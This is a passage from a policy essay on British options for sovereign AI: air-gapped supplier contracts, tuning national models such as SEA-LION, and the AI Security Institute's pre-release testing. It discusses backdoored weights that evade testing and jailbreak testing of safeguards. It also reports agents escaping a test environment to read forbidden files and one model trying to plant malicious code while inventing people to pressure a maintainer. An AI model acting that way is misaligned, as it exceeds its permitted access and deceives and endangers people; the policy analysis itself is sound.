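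1. Google surveys the site to check its space, power, cooling and connections, and draws up a design.
2. A hardware company ships the equipment, already assembled in racks.
3. Someone downloads the software on a separate, connected computer and copies it to a portable drive.
4. Staff carry the drive to the isolated machines and upload the files. They also compute a checksum, a short code that would come out differently if anyone had altered a file on the way.
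5. The system then runs storage, databases, security, monitoring and AI services without contacting Google.

The racks contain Nvidia GPUs to run the models, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). When an analyst asks Gemini about a secret document, the question and answer travel over the facility's internal network and do not leave the building.

A customer may not get Google's best model this way. In April 2026, Sambi wrote in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* that Google already supported Gemini Flash, its faster and lighter line of models, for disconnected customers. Google Cloud's *Generative AI overview* gives a limit of 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 English words, on the text a model can consider at once. The public list of models for the disconnected system, Google Cloud's *Available Generative AI models*, includes only two, both of which turn text into numbers for searching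 and cannot answer questions. Government customers presumably see a longer list. Google's announcement of the British contract mentions "advanced AI and machine learning tools" without naming any, so outsiders can't tell which Gemini model, if any, the ministry has.

### Keys to the data and locks on the model

Suppliers call these systems "sovereign", and the word is fairly accurate for data. Google promised the Ministry of Defence that its critical data would stay on British territory and under its direct control. A Google Cloud white paper describes at least two layers of encryption on customer data and support for customer-managed keys. The Google Cloud documentation explains how to create, delete, import and export keys. Only approved operating partners can read the page on hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant devices that store the most sensitive keys, so it isn't clear from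 public documents who ultimately controls those keys. Still, a ministry that manages its own keys on an isolated network has good reason to think nobody in California can read its files.

Google keeps control of its models under its standard contract, the *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, last modified in April 2026. It provides its generative models on the disconnected system only where Google itself operates the installation. It does not license the models to customers, who can send them requests but "may not download any part" of them. The British and NATO contracts are not public and may give customers more rights, although Google's plan for a dedicated British team to manage the ministry's system is consistent with the standard terms.

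On some newer machines the hardware enforces similar restrictions. In April 2026 the American company Cirrascale announced a disconnected, single-rack Gemini server with eight GPUs. It uses confidential computing, which keeps a running program encrypted so that even someone standing next to the machine can't read it. The model exists only in volatile memory, which empties when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the server, it shuts down, records the violation and has to go back to a supplier, as Cirrascale's chief executive explained in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The customer can own the server outright and still never see the weights. The encryption also keeps the customer's questions and fine-tuning data private, according to the description of the underlying Nvidia technology in Enterprise AI World's *NVIDIA and Google Cloud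 Bring Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises*.

A government that installs Gemini receives nothing comparable to the Polaris blueprints. It can test the model's answers freely but cannot examine what produces them.

The contract allows a customer to fine-tune a Google model and gives it sole use of the result. Google may not use the fine-tuned model, even after the contract ends. But Google owns the intellectual property, and on termination the customer must stop using and delete all Google models, including those it has fine-tuned. If the Royal Navy spent five years tuning Gemini on its sonar recordings and the contract then lapsed, nobody could lawfully use the resulting model. The navy would keep its recordings but would have to start again with another supplier.

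Google treats adapters differently, claiming no ownership of them except for any existing Google property they contain. An adapter is normally a small set of extra weights that a customer trains to work alongside a model without altering it. A British adapter would resemble a British warhead in its ownership, but it would work only with the model it was trained for.

Google also forbids customers to reverse engineer its models or use their output to build a similar model or replace a Google one. A customer that learned from Gemini as British designers learned from the Mark 28 bomb would breach its contract, and Google could suspend its service on suspicion alone.

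Britain would have somewhat more say over the safeguards. Customers can alter or disable the safety filters where a service permits it, and they are responsible for the results. But they must follow a list of prohibited uses that Google may revise during the contract, and they may not use the generative models for clinical purposes.

### Updates and the end of support

Updates to a disconnected system arrive on a portable drive, as the original software did. Google Cloud's *Software support and deprecation policy* provides one year of support for each minor version and at least a year's notice of any change that would break existing services. Customers who operate the system themselves must install each new release within 30 days of hearing about it. To update the model, Cirrascale's customers can briefly connect their server to Google over a private link or exchange it for another with the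 new model already loaded. The exchange is rather like returning Trident missiles to the United States for servicing, except that the old server is empty when it arrives.

If Google withdrew its support altogether, by its own choice or at the American government's direction, the contract would require the customer to stop using the models and delete them. Google could not enforce this remotely, because the machines are air-gapped. In an emergency, a British government might well ignore the contract and keep the machines running.

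Britain would then need people who could run the systems. Google's operators would probably leave or refuse to help, and British engineers would take over an unfamiliar system without patches or technical advice, and perhaps without spare parts. They might keep it running for months or even years. No public estimate exists, and how long it would run depends on details the suppliers don't publish, such as whether any of the software needs periodic reauthorisation.

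Restarting the model could be the weak point. Cirrascale's chief executive said that the model is gone as soon as the power is off, and that loading a new version requires a connection to Google or a replacement server. He did not explain how a customer would reload the existing version after an ordinary power cut. If that also needs Google's help, a customer who lost that help could use the model only until the power next went off.

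Google also sells a connected version, which is almost the same for the customer but far easier to stop. The customer installs a specified Dell server with eight Nvidia GPUs in its own building, and a Google technician sets up Gemini there. All the customer's data stays on the premises, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. But Google must continuously verify over the internet that nobody has interfered with the server's software. If the connection fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the part of the machine that runs the model shuts down until the connection returns, according to the Google Cloud documentation. An American officer had to turn a key before the RAF could launch a Thor missile, whereas this server needs Google's verification for as long as the customer uses the model.

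A government could therefore own the server, guard the building and keep every document inside it, and still lose access to the model within hours. Rules about where data must stay protect a country's secrets from a foreign supplier, but they don't ensure that the supplier's model keeps running.

### The five questions, side by side

The table compares Stargate UK, as OpenAI announced it, with Google's disconnected system on its standard terms.

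| | Hosted: Stargate UK as announced | Disconnected: Google's air-gapped system |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes each part? | OpenAI: the model and its safeguards. Nvidia: the chips. Nscale: the data centres | Google: the model and the cloud software. Other companies: the hardware. The customer: the building, the data and any fine-tuning |
| Who holds it? | OpenAI holds the weights, on chips in Britain | The customer has the machines on its premises, with weights inside that it may not copy |
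| Who can inspect and change it? | OpenAI; customers can test the answers | Google; customers can test the answers, and can fine-tune or adjust filters where the service allows |
| Who decides on its use? | Customers ask, and OpenAI can refuse | The customer, within Google's rules, while Google's staff operate the system |
| How long would it last without the supplier? | Minutes | Possibly months or more, if the customer ignores its duty to delete the model and can restart it alone |

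The disconnected system is clearly better for any work that has to continue through a quarrel with Washington. In day-to-day use it comes fairly close to Trident, since nobody outside the building can read a question or block an answer. The main difference is that British sailors operate Trident, while Google's terms put its own staff in charge of any disconnected installation that runs Gemini. The Ministry of Defence could train British operators to replace them, but under the standard terms it would then lose access to the model.

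## National models tuned from a supplied open-weight base

Singapore has avoided terms like Google's by building its national language model on open weights. A foreign company pays for the base training and publishes the weights. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, then trains the model further on the languages of Southeast Asia. This is close to the version of the Polaris bargain in which the supplier provides a base model and the recipient fine-tunes it, except that nobody had to negotiate a supply agreement. The supplier offers the same weights to everyone and cannot take them back.

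AI Singapore also publishes its methods and scores in enough detail to give a fair idea of how much a recipient adds to the finished system, which was the issue in the role-reversal objection.

### How SEA-LION changed bases

The Singaporean models are called SEA-LION, for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network. According to Computer Weekly, the earlier versions were meant to give the region a sovereign capability, so that its data would not be just a minor part of the training data for American models.

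AI Singapore has used bases from four foreign companies. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced versions built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (TechNode, November 2025) reported the move to a Chinese supplier. The newest version uses Nvidia's Nemotron 3, according to *SEA-LION-v4.8* (AI Singapore, 2026). The token counts for v4 in the table come from *OpenSeal* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026).

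| Version | Base model | Text added in further pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| v3 | Llama (Meta) and Gemma (Google) | Text in 11 languages |
| v4 | Gemma 3 (Google) | About 500 billion tokens |
| v4 | Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | About 100 billion tokens |
| v4.5 | Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | None, only fine-tuning |
| v4.8, smaller | Nemotron 3, 30 billion weights (Nvidia) | 150 billion tokens |
| v4.8, larger | Nemotron 3, 120 billion weights (Nvidia) | 33.5 billion tokens |

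AI Singapore appears to have chosen Qwen for practical reasons. Qwen3-32B covers 119 languages and dialects, and Alibaba Cloud gave technical support with the extra training, while AI Singapore contributed regional data and handled the evaluation. The choice was also only a partial break from American models. AI Singapore built another v4 model on Gemma 3, which led the regional rankings for Tamil and Filipino according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, and it was using an American base again within a year. AI Singapore calls the Nemotron models strong foundations but doesn't explain in detail why it chose them, and they were very poor at Burmese and Tamil.

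Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that developers can choose from dozens of models to build on, so a recipient can change suppliers like this. Britain, by contrast, could not put a French missile in a Trident submarine. AI Singapore has to repeat the tuning for each new base, but it keeps its training data, tests and experienced staff.

### What AI Singapore added, and what it cost

AI Singapore began work on v4.8 with continued pre-training, which uses the same next-fragment prediction as base training but on newly chosen text. This text included instructions and answers in five regional languages, and translations between English and a dozen other languages. AI Singapore also added a lot of code, mathematics and scientific reasoning so that the model would keep its existing skills.

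Fine-tuning came next, mostly by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. The small model writes an answer, the larger one scores each fragment of it, and training adjusts the small model's weights to bring its choices closer to the larger one's. AI Singapore also mixed in ordinary worked examples, then merged the small model's weights with those of a finished Nvidia model.

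The larger model that did the scoring was another Nemotron, with 550 billion weights. So even Singapore's own part of the work relied on an American product, much as the British warhead contains American components.

The training took little computing. Continued pre-training of the 120-billion-parameter version used 32 Nvidia H200 chips for 187 hours, or about 6,000 chip-hours. Fine-tuning added about 2,700 more, an estimate based on the number of chips AI Singapore initially assigned to it. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, both stages would cost about $26,000, though staff, data and failed experiments surely cost far more.

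For the Qwen version, Alibaba had trained the base model, Qwen3-32B, on 36 trillion tokens, and the collaboration with Singapore added 100 billion. Training on a token takes roughly the same amount of computing at either stage, so the further pre-training took about 0.3 per cent of the computing that Alibaba had already done.

Distillation also spared AI Singapore most of the expense of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model may get only one score for a whole attempt, while in distillation a larger model scores every fragment, which provides much more information per attempt. But the small model is unlikely to surpass the one it learns from. A recipient that wanted to go beyond its supplier's best published model would have to do large-scale reinforcement learning itself, which a budget like Singapore's would not cover.

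### How much the scores improved

AI Singapore measures its models on SEA-HELM, a set of tests it wrote with native speakers. A score of zero is no better than guessing. The table compares v4.8 with Nvidia's finished models of the same two sizes, Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Super.

| Language | Nvidia, 30 billion | SEA-LION, 30 billion | Nvidia, 120 billion | SEA-LION, 120 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
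| Burmese | 3.2 | 10.6 | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Tamil | 22.5 | 33.1 | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Thai | 62.9 | 62.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Vietnamese | 60.7 | 64.9 | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Malay | 58.0 | 62.1 | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Filipino | 55.5 | 61.8 | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Indonesian | 65.4 | 65.9 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Average | 46.9 | 51.6 | 49.3 | 63.4 |

Burmese and Tamil account for about three-fifths of the larger model's improvement. The extra training added only two points in Indonesian, which Nvidia's model already handled well. This fits the earlier argument about sonar recordings, that a recipient adds most where it has data the supplier's model lacks.

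Some caution is in order because AI Singapore designed the tests as well as the model, and the scores don't separate the effect of its regional data from that of learning from a model more than four times the size. The smaller model's score for following instructions in Indonesian fell from 88 to 80. Both models were worse than Nvidia's originals at telling safe requests from unsafe ones in Indonesian, although the larger one's score on the same test in Tamil rose from 0 to 66.

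AI Singapore holds the weights, so it has far more control over the finished model than a customer with hosted access would. It publishes v4.5 under the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions on users. The Qwen version of v4 runs on a consumer laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen Powers AI Singapore Latest LLM*. The drawbacks are that the base is usually some months behind the best closed models and that Singapore relies on foreign companies to keep publishing new base models.

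### Training from scratch in Switzerland

Swiss researchers trained their own model from scratch instead of tuning a supplied one. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) lists a team mainly from the two federal institutes of technology, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre. The paper describes the model as "open and compliant", and the team's advisers included two people from the law firm Vischer.

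A team that trains a model from scratch chooses the training texts, so it can later check what the model learned from. It can also design the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into fragments, to suit its own languages. AI Singapore kept Nvidia's tokenizer, which breaks Tamil, Khmer and Lao into about five times as many fragments as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. Text in those languages therefore takes more computing to process, and less of it fits into the model's working context. AI Singapore suspects that this fragmentation limits how much the model can learn from extra Tamil data, but replacing the tokenizer would also have required changing parts of the trained model.

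The disadvantage of starting from scratch is the cost of the base training, which a rule of thumb can estimate. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. For Qwen3-32B, with 32 billion weights and 36 trillion tokens, C comes to about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. If a modern Nvidia chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the job would take about 4.8 million chip-hours, over 500 times as many as AI Singapore used for its larger v4.8 model. At $3 per hour that is about $14 million.

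A small rich country could afford to train a mid-sized model from scratch, if the first attempt worked. Competing with the leading companies costs far more. Silverman's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach that could broaden access* quotes Jonathan Richard Schwarz, the head of AI research at the information company Thomson Reuters, as saying that a billion dollars "might just produce something that is competitive". Schwarz has an interest in this estimate because his company has developed a cheaper method that starts from someone else's model.

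### Lumen Sovereign and its starting point

Britain's candidate is Lumen Sovereign, which the London start-up Cosine announced in June 2026. Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) calls it Britain's first fully sovereign frontier model and lists BAE Systems, BT, HSBC, Lloyds and NatWest among its partners. Vodafone's business division joined in July, according to Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems*. The partners signed memoranda of understanding, under which they help define the model's uses, security and governance. The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE to build a “sovereign” AI* notes that they have not signed contracts to buy it.

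BAE Systems' case for a national model is similar to the case for an independent deterrent. Its paper *Why the UK needs its own ‘Frontier’ AI model* (2026) argues that with one, Britain would still have advanced AI if an enemy cut its undersea cables or satellite links, and could adapt the model quickly to new threats without relying on anyone else.

Reports conflict on how Cosine will make the model. The Next Web reported that Cosine would build it from scratch rather than fine-tune an open-source model. FinTech Global's *Cosine builds UK’s first sovereign frontier AI model* said the same, and added that Cosine had developed all the training data in-house.

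Cosine's own technical summary, however, suggests that the company will start from a trained model. It plans to take a "known-good" mixture-of-experts architecture and "upcycle" it to a larger size. A mixture-of-experts model consists partly of many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Upcycling normally means copying the experts of a trained model to make a bigger one, then training it further so that the copies come to differ. The summary also mentions continual pre-training and an "instruction recovery" step to maintain the model's skill in coding and tool use, which an untrained network would not have.

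Cosine's computing allocation supports the same conclusion. The company expects to use 500,000 chip-hours on Isambard-AI, a government-backed supercomputer in Bristol. The machine has 5,400 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*, so the allocation amounts to less than four days of its full capacity. On the same assumptions as before, it would cover about a tenth of the base training of Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model that is not especially large. Those assumptions are probably generous, because AI Singapore's chips reached only a quarter to a half of the assumed speed when it trained mixture-of-experts models.

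Lumen Sovereign is therefore very likely to begin from an existing model, though Cosine could settle the matter by naming the weights it starts from. On a charitable reading, the two accounts are compatible, because expanding a model and continuing its pre-training goes well beyond ordinary fine-tuning, and Cosine may be using "from scratch" to mean that it made all the added data itself. The distinction still matters to a defence customer, because a model expanded from foreign weights will carry over whatever those weights contain, even if all further training takes place in Bristol.

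Cosine has not yet delivered the model. In July 2026 the project was in its design phase and due for completion by the end of the year, according to Cosine's *Shaping UK Sovereign AI* (2026). By November, Cosine's *Sovereign AI you control* promised two versions, one with a trillion weights and one with 200 billion, from the first quarter of 2027. Cosine has about 30 employees and $15 million in funding, according to a press summary on its *Newsroom* page, so a delay of a few months is hardly surprising.

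Cosine has released Lumen Outpost, a smaller step towards Lumen Sovereign, which it tuned from the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6. Cosine's *Lumen Outpost Benchmark Report* (2026) calls the methods behind Outpost the foundation for Sovereign. On Cosine's own test of programming in less common languages, with three attempts allowed per task, Outpost solved 53.9 per cent of the tasks, Kimi 48.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 47.4 per cent. The tuning clearly helped, but Kimi was already slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 and could do most of what Outpost can.

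If Lumen Sovereign works as planned, customers will run it on their own premises with no outside connection, so no foreign company could withdraw it. It would still depend on American chips and, probably, on the foreign weights it started from.

### What further training can change

Fine-tuning and continued pre-training can teach a model a language, a profession's vocabulary or a different way of behaving. Cosine tuned Outpost for traits such as taking initiative, planning and giving concise updates, and the model's score on an in-house test of working style rose from 22.7 to 29.4 per cent.

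Thomson Reuters went further with Thomson, a model for lawyers and accountants that it built on Qwen for $40 million, with help from researchers at Imperial College London. Silverman reports that it rivals the big companies' models. The main obstacle was catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a model to lose old skills while it learns new ones. The researchers trained the model hard on the new tasks and then blended the old and new weights. In its simplest form, each blended weight is

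w = (1 − a) × w_old + a × w_new

with *a* somewhere between 0 and 1. A higher value keeps more of the new training, and a lower one keeps more of the original model.

The Imperial and Thomson Reuters team also changed the model's values. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that accompanied unwanted behaviour, and adjusted the weights to weaken those patterns while leaving useful abilities alone. Then they trained the model to prefer answers that followed the Public AI Constitution, a set of principles written by experts from several countries. A British team could presumably do the same with its own rules.

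General reasoning is much harder for a recipient to add. AI Singapore's model description, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, lists reasoning, coding and image interpretation among the features inherited from Qwen. AI Singapore added fluency in English and seven regional languages. A recipient can also inherit gaps from the base, as the Tamil tokenizer shows, and may create new ones by leaving something out. AI Singapore included no Filipino in the further pre-training of v4.8, so any progress in Filipino at that stage had to come indirectly from the other languages.

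Small tests can also give a misleading impression of what tuning has damaged. Cosine reports that Outpost's score on COBOL, an old programming language that British banks still use, fell from 70.8 to 68.8 per cent, and blames its own training methods. Those scores match 34 and 33 tasks solved out of 48. The full test had 750 tasks across 13 languages, so it would have had about that many in COBOL, and the decline could easily be chance.

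### Trusting weights that someone else trained

A recipient is more likely to inherit accidental faults than planted ones from a foreign model. But planted faults would matter more in defence, because whoever planted them could make them appear at the worst moment.

Researchers have planted hidden behaviour in models to see whether others could find and remove it. They have generally found that it can survive later training, and that ordinary tests can miss it if they don't include the conditions that trigger it. Methods that examine a model's internal activity are improving but can't yet certify that a model is free of hidden behaviour. The Imperial and Thomson Reuters approach works on unwanted behaviour that the researchers already know to look for. Blending in the original weights may also bring back some of what the new training removed, because blending doesn't separate useful skills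 from hidden faults.

A missile is easier to trust in this respect because the navy can see it go off course in a test firing. It also has only one job, so the navy can learn a good deal about the rest of the stock from a few flights under realistic conditions. But each test is expensive and destroys the missile, so the navy never tests the particular missile it would rely on.

With a model, Britain could test the exact copy it planned to use, as often as it liked and at almost no cost. If a fault appears at random in a fraction *p* of uses, the chance that *n* tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 10,000 tests without a failure, an evaluator could be about 95 per cent confident that the fault occurs in fewer than 3 uses in 10,000.

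That reasoning fails for planted behaviour, which does not appear at random. If the behaviour depends on a rare cue that the testers never try, a million clean results would be no evidence against it. The tests could also miss accidental faults that occur only in real work, since the 10,000 questions may not resemble what a submarine commander or a bank's fraud team would ask.

Open publication gives some protection against planted flaws. Researchers worldwide can examine Qwen or Nemotron, and a company caught planting a flaw in such a widely used model would lose a great deal of business. An American model delivered secretly to Britain would get much less outside scrutiny. But unlike a Trident missile, an open base is also available to an enemy, who could download it, study it at leisure for weaknesses, and try them on the British version.

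Training from scratch reduces the problem without removing it. The Swiss team knows which texts it used and has no foreign supplier to suspect, but a model can still pick up faults from text its makers chose. Brundage's observation that nobody can carefully review so much data applies to a national laboratory as much as to a company.

A recipient can reasonably trust supplied weights for work that people check, such as translating documents or drafting code for engineers to review. Even after further training on British data, it should be much more reluctant to let them act unsupervised where one well-timed failure could be disastrous. The recipient would also have to provide its own safeguards. AI Singapore warns that v4.5 "has not been aligned for safety" and tells users to do their own safety training.

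## Safety testing as Britain's contribution: the AI Security Institute

A country that provides its own safeguards needs people who can find a model's faults, and Britain has more such people than most countries. The government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in their safeguards. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025 (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, 2026). American companies have let it test their models before release. Testing is therefore an obvious candidate for Britain's own contribution, like the warheads it makes for Trident.

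Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) made a version of this case in July in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*. They pointed out that AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, and counted AISI's work among the things Britain can offer other countries in return for advanced AI. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic released a new Mythos model without showing it to AISI first.

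### What AISI received and what it found

How much a tester can learn depends on its access. In Hurel and colleagues' terms, a tester with black-box access sends questions and sees only the answers. Grey-box access also reveals some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access includes the weights, training data and development records.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving AISI and its American counterpart access at various stages of a model's development. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, adds that the findings led Anthropic to change its defences. AISI had far more than black-box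 access, though apparently not a copy of the weights.

Ordinary customers can find out much less. Several independent organisations tried to evaluate Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused some of their test questions and passed others to a weaker model, and that even professional testers could not easily tell which model was answering.

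AISI's best-known results are for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

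The other test, called The Last Ones, was a simulated attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three takeovers show that the model can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. If the attempts were independent, a true rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent would be consistent with the result.

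The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The Decoder reported that a later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

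AISI also tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. It was looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards on many subjects. Anthropic said external testers had failed to find one in over 1,000 hours, according to The Decoder, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

### What a national safety layer would consist of

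Testing can show whether safeguards work, but someone still has to build and run them. Anthropic's products suggest that this could be a separate job from building the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, which Anthropic describes as AI systems that run alongside the model to detect and block dangerous uses. Fable 5 passes certain flagged requests about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, which cannot reason well enough to complete them, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic also keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days as part of its monitoring.

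If Anthropic can put two safety layers on one model, a British body could in principle build a third. The table shows how much of that layer Britain could run if the supplier kept the model's weights.

| Part of the safety layer | What Britain could do without the weights | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Screen its own departments' questions and the answers they receive | Screen other customers, or unblock what the supplier's filters stop |
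| Refusal rules | Send written rules to the model with every request | Retrain the model's refusals, unless the supplier offers fine-tuning |
| Monitoring | Record and review its own staff's use | Look for patterns of misuse among the supplier's other customers |
| Approval before release | Test a hosted copy, then decide whether departments may use it | Stop the supplier from releasing it elsewhere |

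The filters would be fairly easy to run. A department would send each question to a British server, where a classifier would check it and pass it on to the supplier if it was acceptable. The answer would come back through the same server for a second check. Written rules need even less equipment, but they are weaker than trained refusals because a persistent user can sometimes get a model to break them.

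A layer like this could make a hosted model more restrictive but not less. Suppose an analyst at the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence body, needs a working attack to test a defence. The British filter could allow the request, but Anthropic's filter could still send it to the weaker model. Britain would need the supplier's permission to use the model's full ability, however good the British safeguards were.

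The supplier can also set limits that customers don't see. The Decoder reported that when Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic made its help with building frontier language models less effective, rather than having it openly refuse. Anthropic did this by altering the prompts or adjusting the model's internal activity. A British team that used Fable 5 to develop a national model might have received worse help without noticing. AISI could look for this by comparing the public version with an unrestricted one, but Anthropic would have to provide the unrestricted version.

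With the weights, Britain could do nearly everything in the table, including retraining the model to change what it refuses. It still could not monitor the supplier's other customers or stop a release abroad. Unlike most of the table's other items, approval before release depends mainly on legal authority. Parliament could ban companies from selling untested models in Britain, whoever held the weights. AISI has worked without such a law and describes its collaborations with the companies as voluntary.

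### How access narrowed

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June 2026. By then, Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws for about 50 partner organisations, and R&D World reports that the launch of such powerful models had alarmed officials in Washington. Under the order, the White House would create a voluntary process for companies to share models with the American government 30 days before a wider release. The order ruled out turning this into a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The Brennan Center explains that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Treasury and the National Security Agency would set up classified tests.

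A voluntary preview for Washington did not by itself prevent a company from showing the same model to London. But the administration soon became more involved in releases. An export control directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later, in June, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger a launch, although the voluntary process did not yet exist.

On 3 August the White House said it had finalised the testing framework, but it did not publish the document, as Wang reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The review covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

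Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it was the first time the company had excluded AISI from pre-release testing. The Financial Times broke the story, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access. Comparable American organisations did get the model. During external testing, one of Anthropic's partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach.

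### Why Anthropic left AISI out

Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision at the time. It announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations", and that it was working with the American government to extend access to others at home and abroad. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, in line with the Trump administration, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The evidence for such a shift was thin in early September. OpenAI had just let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release, and AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected American organisations.

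An accident at AISI may have contributed. Ticong reports that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs during cyber tests in July, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the supplier's cyber safeguards.

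Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations. AISI also stopped its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). This meant that when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, AISI was not running the tests where it would have been most useful. American support for British warheads also shrank in the 1960s, when Britain had paused its nuclear tests. But no public statement links AISI's pause to Anthropic's decision, and AISI still tested GPT-6 Astra despite the pause.

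Stronger evidence of government pressure came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

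Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House's instruction prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. The official's remark about existing policy fits that account, but the public dates don't prove it, since the request became public more than three weeks after the release. Anthropic had said it was coordinating wider access with the government, so Washington's wishes probably played some part, but it is still unknown whether they were decisive.

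The United States has an understandable reason to go first. A model that finds software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, so whoever receives it first can start repairs sooner. But even a short delay could leave Britain too little time for testing. If American agencies took 25 days of a 30-day preview, AISI would have five days to test the model, and the company would have even less time to act on the results. Testing after the launch can still find problems, but people would already be using the model.

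### The October reversal and the position in December

Washington withdrew the request within weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access to their models. Butcher attributes the change to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and says it covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

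As of early December 2026, access appears to be open again on the same voluntary terms as before. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use it, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It is unclear whether AISI tested the model before its release. Anthropic did have at least one outside assessment, by the American nonprofit evaluator METR. Mowshowitz discusses METR's section on the model's capabilities in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the system card, the technical report that accompanies a release.

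The episode divided people who follow AI policy. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute said in September that any British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious". He argues, in The Next Web's summary, that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A British-led network of testers that depends on early access to American models could then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

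The October reversal counts against the bleakest version of that prediction because it shows that British ministers can still win access back. The American government also has some reason to want a capable second tester. Miles Brundage, who called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent", said AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The administration recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

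But McBride's argument is about how long access will last, and he seems to be right about that. AISI lost access to a major model and regained its place in about six weeks, and it had no enforceable right at any stage.

### Access by law in the European Union

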